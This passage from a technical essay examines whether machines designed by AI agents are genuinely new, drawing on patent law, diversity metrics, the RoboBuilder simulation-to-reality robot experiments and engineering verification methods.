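Most of the criteria measure achievement, so a reinvention can meet them. Koza's programs rediscovered a ladder-shaped electrical filter that George Campbell had patented in 1917. This was impressive because the search received only a set of components and the desired behaviour of the circuit. A language model that draws the same filter, by contrast, has probably read descriptions of it. The working nail clippers that agents designed for FunCADBench arguably meet the first criterion, because American inventors were patenting nail clippers by the 1880s, but nobody would call the agents' designs inventions.

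For language models, then, the criteria need a further condition about what the system had already seen. Koza and his colleagues had a related idea, the AI ratio, which compares how much intelligence the automated method supplies with how much comes from the people who set it up. This addresses the sceptics' central complaint, but nobody has a unit for measuring it. With a language model, it is also unclear whether the people who wrote the training text count among those who set it up.

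### What a patent requires

Patent offices have the most experience of deciding whether machines are new. In the United States, an invention must be useful, novel and non-obvious. The applicant writes a claim, which is a sentence listing the elements of the invention. To test novelty, the examiner looks for a single earlier public source that discloses all of them. Suppose the claim covers a winch with a drum, a ratchet and a brake that works when the cord goes slack. The winch is not novel if an old catalogue shows all three elements arranged in the same way, but it still passes the novelty test if the drum and ratchet appear only in a catalogue and the brake only in a textbook.

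The catalogue and the textbook together may still make the winch obvious. The test is whether the whole invention would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field before the application was filed. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the US Supreme Court told courts to consider the earlier work, how the invention differs from it and the level of ordinary skill. They may also consider whether others had tried and failed to meet the same need. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the court added that a combination of familiar elements is likely to be obvious if it produces only predictable results. The sceptics' charge of mere rearrangement can therefore be tested by checking whether the combination does something unexpected, which would make it less likely to be judged obvious.

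Under the statute, the way someone made an invention also can't count against it, so a search that tries a million designs and keeps one is as acceptable as a flash of insight.

Patent tests are a limited measure of newness. A lawyer can make a claim novel by adding details until no earlier source contains them all, so non-obviousness is usually the harder test. Examiners have limited time to search, and the invention doesn't have to be better than what exists. Obviousness is also judged against the skill of an ordinary engineer, which can change. If ordinary engineers routinely use design agents, a machine that any such agent would propose may become obvious. The US Patent and Trademark Office asked for public comments on this problem in 2024.

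### Who may be named as the inventor

Whether a design is new and whether a machine can be its legal inventor are separate questions, though news about patents often confuses them. The best-known cases concern DABUS, an AI system owned by the American developer Stephen Thaler. Starting in 2018, Thaler applied for patents on a food container with a fractal surface and a light that flashes in a pattern designed to attract attention. He named DABUS as the inventor and said that no person had conceived either product.

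The British, European and US patent offices rejected the applications because an inventor has to be a person. A US federal appeals court agreed in 2022, as did the UK Supreme Court in 2023. Neither court decided whether the container or the light was new. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but a higher court reversed the decision the following year. South Africa granted a patent in 2021, but its patent office checks only whether an application meets the formal requirements. Neither the refusals nor the South African patent is therefore evidence of whether the designs were new.

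In November 2025 the US patent office issued revised guidance that treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases. Only a human can be an inventor, and that person must have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The earlier guidance, from February 2024, used a test borrowed from the rules for joint inventors, which required a significant human contribution. The new guidance keeps that test when several people worked together but drops it when one person worked with an AI system.

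A machine designed from a physical goal might pass every test of newness and still have no inventor whom the law recognises. US courts have held that a general goal or a research plan does not amount to conception, and a person who asks for a machine that fetches a cup and receives a finished design has supplied little more than a goal. Someone who reworks the design in detail would have a better claim to be its inventor.

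### Measuring variety

Variety is different again from newness, although the two often appear together in tables of results. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced a measure that works like a count of the different items in a set. First, a similarity function compares every pair of designs and gives a number, typically between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). The results go into a square table, K, with a row and a column for each of the n designs. Dividing K by n and calculating its eigenvalues gives n numbers, λ₁ to λₙ, that add up to 1. If all designs are either identical or wholly different, the eigenvalues above zero are simply the share of each kind. The score is the exponential of their entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread:

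VS = exp[−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + λ₂ ln λ₂ + … + λₙ ln λₙ)]

Suppose an agent produces two identical winches and a lever that has nothing in common with them. The rows of K are (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Dividing K by 3 gives eigenvalues of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The zero adds nothing to the entropy, which is 0.270 + 0.366, or about 0.637, so the score is exp(0.637), or about 1.89. The set contains two kinds of machine, but it scores a little under 2 because one kind is more common. The score for three designs can range from 1, if they are identical, to 3, if they have nothing in common.

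Friedman and Dieng prefer the Vendi score to average dissimilarity, which becomes less sensitive as variety grows. For two, four and eight equally common and wholly different kinds of design, the Vendi score is 2, 4 and 8, while average dissimilarity is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 if each design is also compared with itself. Terwiesch and colleagues used a version of average dissimilarity for their ideas, so small differences in score between their most diverse groups could correspond to larger differences in the number of kinds.

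The choice of measure can change the result. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 measures and separates three things that people call diversity: how many kinds there are (variety), how evenly the items are spread among them (balance), and how different the kinds are from each other (disparity). Average distance was the most widely used measure, but several others did better on all three. The tests used texts and simulated points, so the ranking may not hold for machines. The choice of similarity function matters at least as much. In *RoboBuilder*, a hundred robots by the agent Opus 5.5 count as 13 different designs when compared by how they work, but only 4 when compared by how they look.

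The Vendi score is convenient because it doesn't require a comparison with earlier designs, but for the same reason it can't detect whether a design is new. An agent that copied a hundred very different entries from *507 Mechanical Movements*, an illustrated handbook from 1868, could score close to 100, while one that drew the same new machine a hundred times would score 1.

### Distance from a comparison set

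Other measures do compare designs with earlier ones. Novelty search scores a design by its distance from its nearest predecessors, and *RoboBuilder* adapts this method to compare agents' designs with those of ordinary search programs. The result depends on which search designs are used. The agents' robots were about 8 to 9 times as far from one pool of search designs as those designs were from each other. For another pool, which contained variations on a simple car, the ratio was about 15 to 20.

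The paper says that agents "invent" mechanisms such as whegs and cable cars because the search programs never found them. But whegs, which combine wheels and legs, take their name from robots that a laboratory at Case Western Reserve University built in the early 2000s, and cable cars are far older. The measure is useful for comparing design methods on the same task, but it can't show that a design is historically new, because the comparison set contains only what a few search programs produced.

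A larger set would help, but a single missing document could still overturn the conclusion. A small distance isn't conclusive either, because a slight change in shape can make a mechanism work in a way that no earlier one did.

### The A-Lab's materials

A dispute in materials science shows how a claim of newness can fail under inspection. In November 2023, a team led by Gerbrand Ceder in Berkeley, California, reported in *Nature* that an automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted over 17 days. Calculations had predicted that the compounds would be stable. Software proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and another program identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. The team called the compounds new to the lab because its recipe software had not been trained on data that included them. As far as the team knew, nobody had reported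 making most of them before.

Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues then examined each product and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In some cases, the program's fit to the X-ray data was too poor to show what the lab had made. More fundamentally, the predicted crystals had each element in its own set of positions, but in real crystals two elements often share positions at random. The critics judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with this kind of disorder. Ceder replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better.

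The claim needed two separate checks, one that the lab had made the compound it described and another that nobody had made that compound before. If the furnace had produced something else, looking up the predicted compound in a database could not reveal the mistake. Similarly, an agent might describe a "self-locking friction drive" that nobody has published, when an ordinary ratchet actually holds the load. A search for earlier work therefore has to start from what the machine does when tested, not from the agent's description.

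### The standards applied

The table applies the standards to four results from earlier sections. The judgements are based on the published evidence, not on review by a patent examiner or expert panel, and some are uncertain.

| Result | New to history? | Boden's form | Concept-knowledge theory | Koza's criteria | Patent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST5 antenna | Shape probably new | Exploratory, after people changed the space | People supplied the concept | Met, with a gold award in 2004 | Probably novel, obviousness unclear |
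| Columbia's linkages | Measurements probably new, arrangements unclear | Exploratory | People supplied the curve and types of joint | No comparison with human designers | Novelty possible, obviousness unclear |
| FunCADBench's mechanisms | Unknown, mostly familiar kinds of machine | Mostly combinational or exploratory | Mostly within existing knowledge | Arguably met by reinventing patented devices | Obviousness a likely problem |
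| *RoboBuilder*'s robots | Unknown, though some mechanisms are old | Combinational and exploratory | Agents chose concepts, many of them known | No comparison with human designers | Details may be novel, obviousness unclear |

The antenna has the strongest claim to being a new design, partly because it competed with a human design for a real customer. Its shape was new, but wire antennas are a very old kind of device. Mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century that every curve in a very broad class can be traced by some linkage, but that linkage may need impractically many bars, so the achievement was finding a simple one.

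FunCADBench provides the least evidence about newness. Zhang and colleagues chose many of its tasks from familiar objects, and their instructions ask for "a complete and recognizable CAD assembly", which does little to encourage unusual designs. *RoboBuilder* gives agents more reason to look for unusual mechanisms because ordinary cars can't get past its obstacles. The paper shows a gallery of inventive designs, which the researchers selected by features such as large printed parts and unusual mixtures of components. Many of these designs never crossed their obstacle, even in simulation, so they don't meet Boden's requirement that a creative idea also be valuable.

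### A test that would settle more

A better test would set a physical goal and forbid the known solutions. For example, a machine must raise a 2 kg box by 60 cm and hold it there without power, but it may not use a drum, lever, ramp, screw, rack, scissor mechanism or piston. The organisers would have to define these exclusions by how each mechanism works, or an agent could use a drum and call it a "rotating sleeve". In concept-knowledge theory's terms, the restrictions push the designer to extend the idea of a lifting machine.

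Choosing which solutions to exclude is difficult. If the organisers allow a solution they know, such as the twisted cords, a model may recall it from its training data. If they exclude every solution they know, the goal may be impossible, and a failure would then show very little. The organisers could give several goals to the agent, human engineers and an evolutionary search. An agent's failure would be informative on the goals that the engineers achieve.

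Each design that passed its functional tests would then go to independent searchers, who would look for prior art, meaning earlier work that discloses the same thing. They would start from the machine's behaviour in the tests and list its elements and what each one does. Then they would search patents, journals, old catalogues and videos in several languages for the closest match. Designs by humans and by AI systems would get the same number of search hours, fixed in advance, and the searchers would publish the closest match even if they thought the design was new.

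Finally, a panel of mechanical engineers would judge the designs without knowing where they came from. Someone would first redraw all of them in one style, since agents and people may have recognisable drawing habits. The organisers would also add obscure mechanisms from expired patents. If the panel called 12 out of 20 of these old mechanisms new, its opinion of the agents' designs would be unreliable.

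The panel could also help judge obviousness. Before seeing any designs, each engineer would receive the goal and the restrictions and write down the solutions they would try. A machine that several of them had already described would be hard to call non-obvious, and the written record would guard against hindsight, which makes most good ideas look easy. A working design that nobody on the panel had anticipated, and that the searchers couldn't find anywhere, would be much stronger evidence of invention than a large distance from a pool of simulated cars. One such design could still be luck, so the test should compare how often agents, engineers and evolutionary searches produce them from the same goals.

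## Whether designs that pass in simulation work when built

A machine can be new and still not work, and most of the machines that agents have designed exist only in a simulator. A few have been made, such as the printed cup-reaching device from the FunCADBench team and OpenAI's prototypes, whose files needed several revisions before a manufacturer could use them. But single prototypes can't show how often success in simulation carries over to the real world. Most of the evidence on that comes from *RoboBuilder*, which defines the sim-to-real gap as a probability:

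Δ = Pr[Y = 0 | V = 1]

V is a design's result in simulation (1 for a pass), and Y is its result when built (0 for a failure). The gap is the share of designs passing in simulation that fail when built. If 20 designs pass in simulation and 5 of them fail when built, the gap is 25%.

The gap can be large even when the simulator is usually right. Suppose an agent proposes 100 winches, of which 10 would work when built. The simulator passes all 10, but it also passes one in ten of the other 90. Its results are correct for 91 of the 100 winches, but 9 of the 19 that pass will fail, which is a gap of 47%. If only 2 of the 100 would work on a harder job, the same simulator passes those 2 and about 10 bad ones, and the gap exceeds 80%. So we should expect the gap to widen on harder tasks even if the simulated physics is just as accurate.

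### Early experience with small robots

Evolutionary roboticists faced the gap between simulation and reality early because their searches need so many trials that running them all on real robots is slow. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought it nearly certain that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested whether programs would transfer better from a simulation based on careful measurements of the robot. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot about 6 cm across, and evolved neural networks that steered it around obstacles or towards a lamp. One search needed 1000 evaluations of 40 seconds each, which would have taken 11 hours on the real robot but took 40 minutes to an hour in simulation on a workstation.

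The researchers measured how much the real robot's sensors and motors fluctuated, then ran the searches with no random noise, with the measured amount and with twice that amount. They scored out of 10 how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation. For avoiding obstacles, the average was 6.2 without noise, 8.0 with the measured amount and 6.8 with twice that amount. For finding the lamp, the averages were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4, in the same order.

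The failures show that a search can exploit a simulation with either too little noise or too much. Without noise, one controller scored well by turning exactly 90 degrees every time and circling the room forever. The real robot's turns varied slightly, so it drifted off this path and hit things on the controller's blind side. With double noise, another controller depended on the noise to move forward. When the robot faced the lamp, the signals from its two light sensors were too weak to drive it forward unless the exaggerated fluctuations raised them. The real robot jittered from side to side instead.

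Jakobi and colleagues scored the behaviour by eye. They thought the Khepera was probably far easier to simulate than many other robots, and they expected their method to become less practical as a robot's interactions with its surroundings became more complex.

A later remedy was to make the search avoid solutions that the simulator models poorly. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes a function that predicts, from a few features of a solution, how well its simulated behaviour will match reality. A few trials on the real robot are enough to estimate the function. The search then looks for solutions that score well in simulation and are likely to behave the same way on the real robot. When Koos and colleagues tested this approach in 2012 on a small wheeled robot and a four-legged walker, they needed only about ten trials on each real robot.

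All these experiments changed the controller and kept the same body. The Khepera's sensors needed measuring only once, because the same measurements applied to every controller. An agent that redesigns the whole machine may replace its wheels with legs, and measuring a rubber tyre's grip doesn't reveal the grip of a printed plastic foot. The simulator therefore has to model parts accurately in arrangements that nobody has built. The agent also keeps any design that passes, so if the simulator overestimates friction, the surviving designs will tend to rely on friction. Lipson and Pollack's printed robots had this problem in 2000, when their limbs slipped on the real floor.

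### A box of parts and ten obstacles

*RoboBuilder*, which a team at MIT released in November 2026, measures the gap for robots whose bodies change in this way. The agent designs from a real box of 3,057 toy-style building pieces of 132 types, including bricks, beams, gears, axles, chains, wheels and ten motors. By the researchers' rough count, 25 pieces can be assembled in about 10⁶⁸ ways, and the typical successful robot has 114 pieces.

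The agent also writes the robot's program, a timed list of motor commands. The robot has no sensors that could change these commands, so it can't detect and correct for a slipping wheel.

The ten obstacles are a ramp, a wall, steps, a gap, a gap with a drop, a narrow bridge, a rope, round bumps, a seesaw and a U-turn on a tilted plate. Each has three levels of difficulty, making 30 tasks. The agent has 30 simulations to find a robot that crosses. If it fails, it gets 30 more and may design one part for 3D printing and use up to four copies of it. A checking program rejects designs that couldn't be built, such as those where two parts overlap or an axle could slide out. To pass, a robot must reach the goal in time and stay upright there for five seconds. It must also do this when it starts 1 mm off line and when its commands arrive 50 milliseconds late.

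Each of four agents attempted every task once: Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI. The researchers built every design that passed in simulation by hand and filmed it on a physical copy of the course. Each robot had up to three tries and needed to succeed only once. In total, the researchers built 135 robots, including later redesigns and those used to calibrate the simulator, in an estimated 240 hours.

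### Correcting the simulator

The first version of the simulator used public data and estimates for friction, joint strength and motor power. Fifteen early designs passed in it, but when the researchers built them, none crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, long frames sagged until their joints came apart, gears lifted away from each other, and loads shifted on slopes.

The researchers then asked Opus 5.5 to correct the simulator. The agent first requested simple measurements, which people carried out. They tilted a course board until a plain brick slid at 23 degrees, which gives a coefficient of friction of tan 23°, or 0.42. They also hung beams from a pinned joint until it turned. The joint held about 4.5 newton millimetres, enough to support about 5 g at the end of a 10 cm arm. The simulator had assumed 24.5 newton millimetres, enough to support 25 g.

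Next, the agent compared films of real runs with simulations of the same robots. In symbols, it looked for the settings θ that minimise

ℓ(S_θ(x₁), O₁) + ℓ(S_θ(x₂), O₂) + … + ℓ(S_θ(xₙ), Oₙ)

Here S_θ(x) is the simulated run of robot x, O is the film of the real run, and ℓ measures how far the two differ at matching moments. The agent proposed changes one at a time and judged each one itself, without an optimisation program calculating this sum. It kept a change only if the simulation then reproduced the outcomes in one set of films and also in a second set.

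Many of the changes added kinds of failure that the simulator had left out. After a battery box came off one robot on a steep ramp, the simulator was changed so that joints between bricks could break. Badly supported gears could also slip in the simulator, because another robot's motor had whined while its wheels stood still. Simulated battery power now dropped under load, and overloaded chains skipped teeth.

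The corrected simulator predicted 35 of the 38 filmed runs that the researchers had labelled, including 9 of the 10 in the second set. Results from the second set had influenced which changes were kept, so the robots that agents designed afterwards are a fairer test.

### How many simulated passes held

Of the 86 new designs that passed in the corrected simulator, 57 crossed the real course. The real-world failure rate among designs that passed in simulation fell from 100% to 34%, although the two figures come from different sets of designs.

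| Level | Tasks passed in simulation | Robots that then crossed the real course | Share that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 of 40 | 30 | 77% |
| 2 | 28 of 40 | 19 | 68% |
| 3 | 19 of 40 | 8 | 42% |
| All | 86 of 120 | 57 | 66% |

As difficulty increases, fewer designs pass in simulation, and a smaller share of those work when built. At the hardest level, 19 of 40 attempts passed in simulation, and 8 of those 19 robots (42%) crossed the real obstacle. Because the sample is small, a standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 23% to 64%. The decline is consistent with the winch arithmetic above, but harder obstacles also strain the robots in ways that the simulator may model less accurately.

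Testing real robots can also change which agent looks best. Opus 5.5 passed the most tasks in simulation, 24 of 30 against 23 for GPT-6 Astra, but 17 of Astra's robots crossed the real courses, compared with 15 of Opus's. With one attempt per task, this difference may be luck, but it suggests a ranking based only on simulation is unreliable when the agents are this close.

The robots that failed usually stalled at a step or an edge, fell off, tipped over or hung under the rope. Some failures had causes that a simulation of the intended design would not include, such as gears that a person had fitted too tightly or a frame that came out slightly asymmetrical. Robots with fewer pieces tended to do better. In a random pair of one success and one failure, the success has fewer pieces about two thirds of the time. Harder obstacles may need more pieces, so this doesn't prove that simplicity was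 the cause. But the agents clearly used more pieces than they needed, since the typical passing design had 2.6 times as many as the one with the fewest for the same task.

### One round of repairs

The researchers returned the 18 designs that failed at the first two levels to the agents that had produced them. Each agent got the films, the matching simulation and tools to compare them. It had to record where the films and the simulation diverged and whether the design, the simulator or the assembly was at fault.

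The agent could then make a small correction to its own copy of the simulator. The correction counted only if the old design now failed in simulation the same way it had on film. Before anyone built the redesign, it had to pass the usual tests and at least three of five further simulations. These varied the motor strength, speed and starting position, as well as anything the agent was unsure about.

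After the robot's spoked wheels spun against a real ridge, Opus 5.5 lowered the simulated friction between hard plastic and the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30, and the same robot then failed in simulation too. Its replacement, which used slowly driven whegs, crossed the real bumps. In another case, GPT-6.1 Sol found that the simulator had the rope touching a wheel's outer edge, when the real rope sat deeper, in the wheel's groove. This error is similar to the neglected cord thickness that stalled the winch in the opening example.

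After this round, 5 of the 18 failures remained. One agent found no redesign that passed the tests, and four redesigns failed again on the real course. The share of simulated passes at these two levels that also passed on the real course rose from 73% to 93%.

A second attempt might have achieved much of this improvement even without the films. If each of the 18 failed robots had been replaced by a fresh design with the original 73% chance of success, about 13 would have been fixed, which is what happened. That estimate is probably too high, because the tasks the first robots failed were probably harder than average, and a fresh design might also have failed in simulation. However, the experiment had no group of agents that redesigned without seeing the films. The researchers also didn't separate the effect of correcting the simulator from the effect of watching the failure, though they think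 most of the gain came from redesign after watching.

The agents did at least respond sensibly to each failure. When a robot had got partway across, they usually replaced the mechanism, and all seven robots with a new mechanism crossed. When a robot had barely started, they usually adjusted the same machine, which worked in five of seven cases.

### Search with the same budget

Random search and a genetic algorithm passed no tasks when they used the full box of parts and the same 30 simulations per task. With 300 simulations at the easiest level, they passed in 3 of 20 runs. Restricting the search to a family of cars that people had designed let each method pass one easy task.

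This supports the view that a language model's knowledge lets it start with a sensible guess. But 30 simulations allow only five generations of six robots, while Lipson and Pollack's search needed about 100,000 evaluations. The comparison shows that agents need far fewer tests, which matters when tests are expensive. Search might still find these machines with enough time, and the researchers describe their searches as a reference rather than the strongest possible baselines.

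When each model had to rely on its knowledge alone and write a design in one attempt, without checks or a simulator, the best passed only 2 of the 30 tasks.

### One robot for every obstacle

A more realistic machine has to meet several requirements at once. In a separate task, each agent had 300 simulations to design one robot that could cross all ten obstacles at the easiest level, using a different program for each obstacle. The agents had to print the robot's whole structure but could use any number of printed part types. Every agent had solved nine or ten of these obstacles with separate robots, but no single robot crossed more than six. On the real courses, the robots by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each crossed six obstacles, Astra's crossed five and Sonnet's crossed two.

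The requirements conflict. A robot needs clearance under its body for the bumps, a narrow track for the bridge, a long reach for the wall, and a light body that can hang from above for the rope. Human engineers often have to compromise between such requirements or find a concept that avoids the conflict.

Splitting the work among agents, with one for each obstacle and another to combine the results, helped in some versions. In the best version, three of the four models produced a robot that crossed seven obstacles in simulation. An earlier version reduced Opus 5.5's score from five to two. Each version ran only once, so a difference of one obstacle means little.

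### Varied machines, few changes of mind

The agents' designs varied much more than those from the searches. The table gives average distances to the five nearest search designs, based on features of how the robots work, such as weight, gearing and points of contact with the ground. A distance of 1 is typical between two search designs. The variety score is the Vendi score for 100 designs.

| | Distance from search designs | Different designs among 100 | Runs that passed with the first idea |
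|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 9.3 | 11.7 | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.3 | 10.2 | 40% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.8 | 9.5 | 53% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 25% |
| Full-inventory search | 1.0 | 3.4 | – |

(With the simpler family of cars as the comparison, Opus 5.5's variety score is 13.)

These distances are measured from designs produced by searches, which were mostly unsuccessful wheeled and tracked vehicles. A competent design of almost any other kind would therefore be far from them, even if it were a known machine such as a whegs robot or a cable car.

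Most of the variety in the designs comes from the obstacles, since different agents tended to design similar machines for the same obstacle. Of the 120 final designs, 87 ran on wheels, and these passed 79% of their tasks. The 25 that used legs, arms or rotors passed 44%, but agents used them mainly where the obstacle ruled out an ordinary car.

Within a task, the agents rarely switched to a different concept. The researchers counted a switch when an agent replaced at least a third of the parts and noticeably changed the robot's appearance, and only 4% of the steps from one simulation to the next met that definition. The agents had explicit instructions to compare several quite different concepts and not to settle for the first workable idea. Agents that failed kept to the same approach, typically running 33 simulations in a row without improvement.

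This looks like the design fixation that researchers have found in models' written ideas, and it probably hurt the agents' results on the hardest obstacles. On average, trying a new idea improved the best result so far by three to four times as much as refining an old one. But agents that tried more ideas didn't pass more tasks. Sonnet 5.5 tried the most ideas before passing and solved the fewest tasks, while Opus 5.5 often began with a concept that worked. Forcing an agent to explore may therefore help less than improving its first choice.

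### Robots that bend

In *Bridging Language and Physics*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built three continuum robots, which bend along their whole length like an octopus's arm. In their designs, motors bend the robot by pulling on cables called tendons. Continuum robots are hard to simulate because they deform and touch things in many places at once.

In their system, one GPT-5 agent proposes concepts and another writes the file that describes the robot to the simulator. Automatic tests check whether the robot collapses, collides with itself or doesn't respond to its motors. Other agents fit the robot into its surroundings and criticise the design, which goes through up to eight revisions. The system then uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to search for a way to control the finished body.

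The system produced 15 designs for each of 14 tasks. About 96% were valid, meaning they were plausible robots of this kind and ran in simulation without breaking down. Only 26.7% did the task, according to the paper's summary, though its results by task average 27.6%. Success rates ranged from 79% for pushing a button to 7% for opening drawers and zero for brushing a wall with controlled force. These rates depend on both the robot's body and its training, so a robot may have failed only because the training found no good way to move it. The design agent also received feedback only on whether its design was valid, not on whether the robot had done the task, which Chen and colleagues recognise as a limitation.

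They then selected three high-performing designs, 3D-printed the parts and assembled them. One was an arm that curls into a spiral to catch a moving object, another was a three-fingered gripper, and the third had six fingers that twist together around small, delicate things. All three did their tasks, and their movements looked much like the simulated ones.

This shows that some of the designs work when built, but it isn't enough to measure the gap between simulation and reality. The researchers chose designs that had done well, for tasks where the robot's base had room for motors, and compared the movements by eye. Even with designs picked at random, all three would work about one time in twenty if 63% of such designs failed.

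Other designs that did well in simulation could not be made at all. Simulated tendons could run straight through parts of the body, and simulated motors could be stronger than any real motor of practical size and weight. *RoboBuilder* largely avoids this problem because its agents can use only parts in the box, with their real sizes and measured weights. This restriction probably helps explain why so many of its designs worked when built, but it also limits what its agents can design.

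A better simulator for bending robots may help. Shentu, Baldassini and colleagues built one for tendon-driven robots (*Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?*, 2026) and checked it against an established theory of flexible rods and against real hardware. Controllers trained in the simulator worked on the real robot without further training. The next step would be to use it for bodies designed by agents, whose shapes are not known in advance.

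### Conditions that nobody has tested

The 66% result shows that a corrected simulator can be useful for new robots from the same box of parts. It isn't known whether the result would hold for other materials and joints. There is even less evidence about what the simulator gains from individual failures. After a robot failed, the agent redesigned it for the same course, and nobody checked whether the correction made the simulator more accurate for other robots. A stronger test would use the corrected simulator to design new machines for new obstacles, and compare them with machines designed using the uncorrected version.

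The researchers also didn't build the designs that agents had optimised for weight or speed. Agents typically reduced a robot's weight to between 52% and 70% of the original, and its crossing time to between 22% and 58%. Building these designs would test the simulator severely, because an agent that removes every gram that isn't needed to pass in simulation also removes the margin that would absorb the simulator's errors.

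The researchers did not build any single-obstacle designs that failed in simulation, so nobody knows how many of those would have worked. Some probably would have, since two of the robots designed for all ten obstacles crossed one more obstacle in reality than in the official simulated test.

Heavy machines are the largest untested case. The typical robot weighed about half a kilogram, and the winch in the opening example has to lift a box four times as heavy. Results at that size can't simply be scaled up. Doubling every dimension of a machine makes it eight times as heavy, but the cross-section of each part becomes only four times as large, so the machine's own weight puts twice as much stress on the material. Larger motors also produce more heat, which is harder to get rid of.

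These robots also had to work only briefly, crossing a short course and then standing for five seconds, whereas a winch may have to hold its load overnight and do the same job thousands of times. Joints loosen, plastic slowly stretches under constant load, and metal can crack after many repetitions of a force it easily withstands once. A simulation of a few seconds does not show these effects unless someone adds them to the model, and a few short tries on a real course are unlikely to show them either.

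## What it takes to verify a machine nobody has built before

Suppose the repaired winch from the opening example lifts the box on its first real trial. This shows only that one copy of the winch can lift one box once. It doesn't show what will happen if the box catches under a shelf, if somebody walks underneath, or after the gears have done 10,000 lifts. To call the winch safe, people need good reason to expect that it won't hurt anyone in the conditions where it will be used, including conditions nobody has tested.

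Verification checks that a design meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that those requirements match what users need. If a winch is required to lift a 2 kg box and does so, it passes verification. But if people in the workshop will also hang 6 kg boxes on the hook, the requirement was wrong, and repeating the 2 kg test won't reveal the mistake.

### The engineer's methods

Verification usually starts with a list of load cases, the situations in which forces act on the machine. An ordinary lift puts 19.6 N on the winch's cord. If the box slips and drops 5 cm before the ratchet catches it, and the cord stretches 1 mm for every 2 N of pull, the force peaks at about 85 N, more than four times the box's weight. This is easy to calculate once somebody has thought of the slip. Crane designers can take most of their load cases from standards that draw on a long history of accidents.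 The designer of a machine that works in a new way has no such history to draw on and has to work out what accidents could happen.

Finite-element analysis (FEA) calculates what each load does to each part. The software divides the part into thousands of small pieces and finds how far they move before the forces balance. It then uses these movements to calculate the stress, the force per unit of area inside the material. Of all the methods here, FEA depends least on earlier machines, because the same physics applies to a new shape. But someone still has to enter the loads, how the part is held and the material's properties, and experience with similar parts guides those choices. For example, a 3D-printed part is often weaker between its layers, so an analysis that treats it as solid plastic can overestimate its strength.

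To allow for such errors, engineers use a safety factor, the strength of the material divided by the highest expected stress. A part that can take 45 megapascals (MPa) and carries 15 has a safety factor of 3. The factor is typically 1.5 for aircraft structures, because their designers know the loads and materials very well, and commonly about 5 for wire rope in hoists. These figures come from long experience of which parts held and which broke. An engineer who applies a hoist's factor to an unfamiliar mechanism is assuming that the calculations are about as reliable as they are for hoists. Extra strength also doesn't prevent failures in which nothing breaks, such as the ratchet's catch bouncing out of its wheel.

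A structure can be dangerous before engineers understand it well. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

Fatigue analysis estimates how long a part will last under repeated loads. Engineers load samples repeatedly until they break, which gives the number of cycles N that the material survives at each level of stress. A common rule of thumb adds up the share of life that each kind of load uses, and predicts failure when the total reaches 1:

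n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + … = 1

Suppose a gear in the winch would survive 100,000 ordinary lifts or 2,000 slips, and the winch makes 20 lifts a day for five years, or 36,500 in all. If one lift in 50 involves a slip, the ordinary lifts and the slips each use up about 36% of the gear's life, for a total of about 72%, and the gear should last. If one in 20 does, the total is about 126%, and the gear will probably break before the five years are up. Manufacturers of established machines know roughly how often such things happen from what customers send back, but for a new machine the rate is a guess.

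Engineers use tolerance analysis to check whether the parts still fit when each one is slightly the wrong size. If the gap beside the ratchet depends on four parts, each accurate to within 0.2 mm, the gap can be off by 0.8 mm in the worst case. The four errors are rarely all large and in the same direction, so engineers often take the square root of the sum of the squares instead, which gives 0.4 mm. This method assumes the errors are independent, which is not true if the printer makes every part slightly too big. Engineers can learn that only from experience with the printer.

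Engineers use hazard analysis to look for ways the machine could hurt someone. In one method, they go through the parts and work out what happens if each fails. In another, the fault tree, they start from an accident, such as a falling box, and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If the ratchet and a separate brake each fail once in 1,000 lifts, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million lifts. But if the same frame holds both, one crack can disable them together, and this may happen far more often. Engineers know many of these shared causes from past accidents, but they can easily miss one in an unfamiliar layout.

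### Counting trials

Tests on real machines can reveal failures that nobody predicted, but it takes a lot of them to show that failures are rare. If the machine fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

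If a machine completes n independent trials without failing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This approximation works well once n reaches about 30, but after three clean trials it gives 100%, while the exact bound is 63%. Thirty clean trials show only that the failure rate is probably below 10%, and 300 lower the bound to 1%. Showing that a machine fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,700 trials if one fails.

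Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This is a little too optimistic, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of driving its first million without a failure. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is three per million miles. They also point out that the inference holds only while conditions stay the same, and that other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them.

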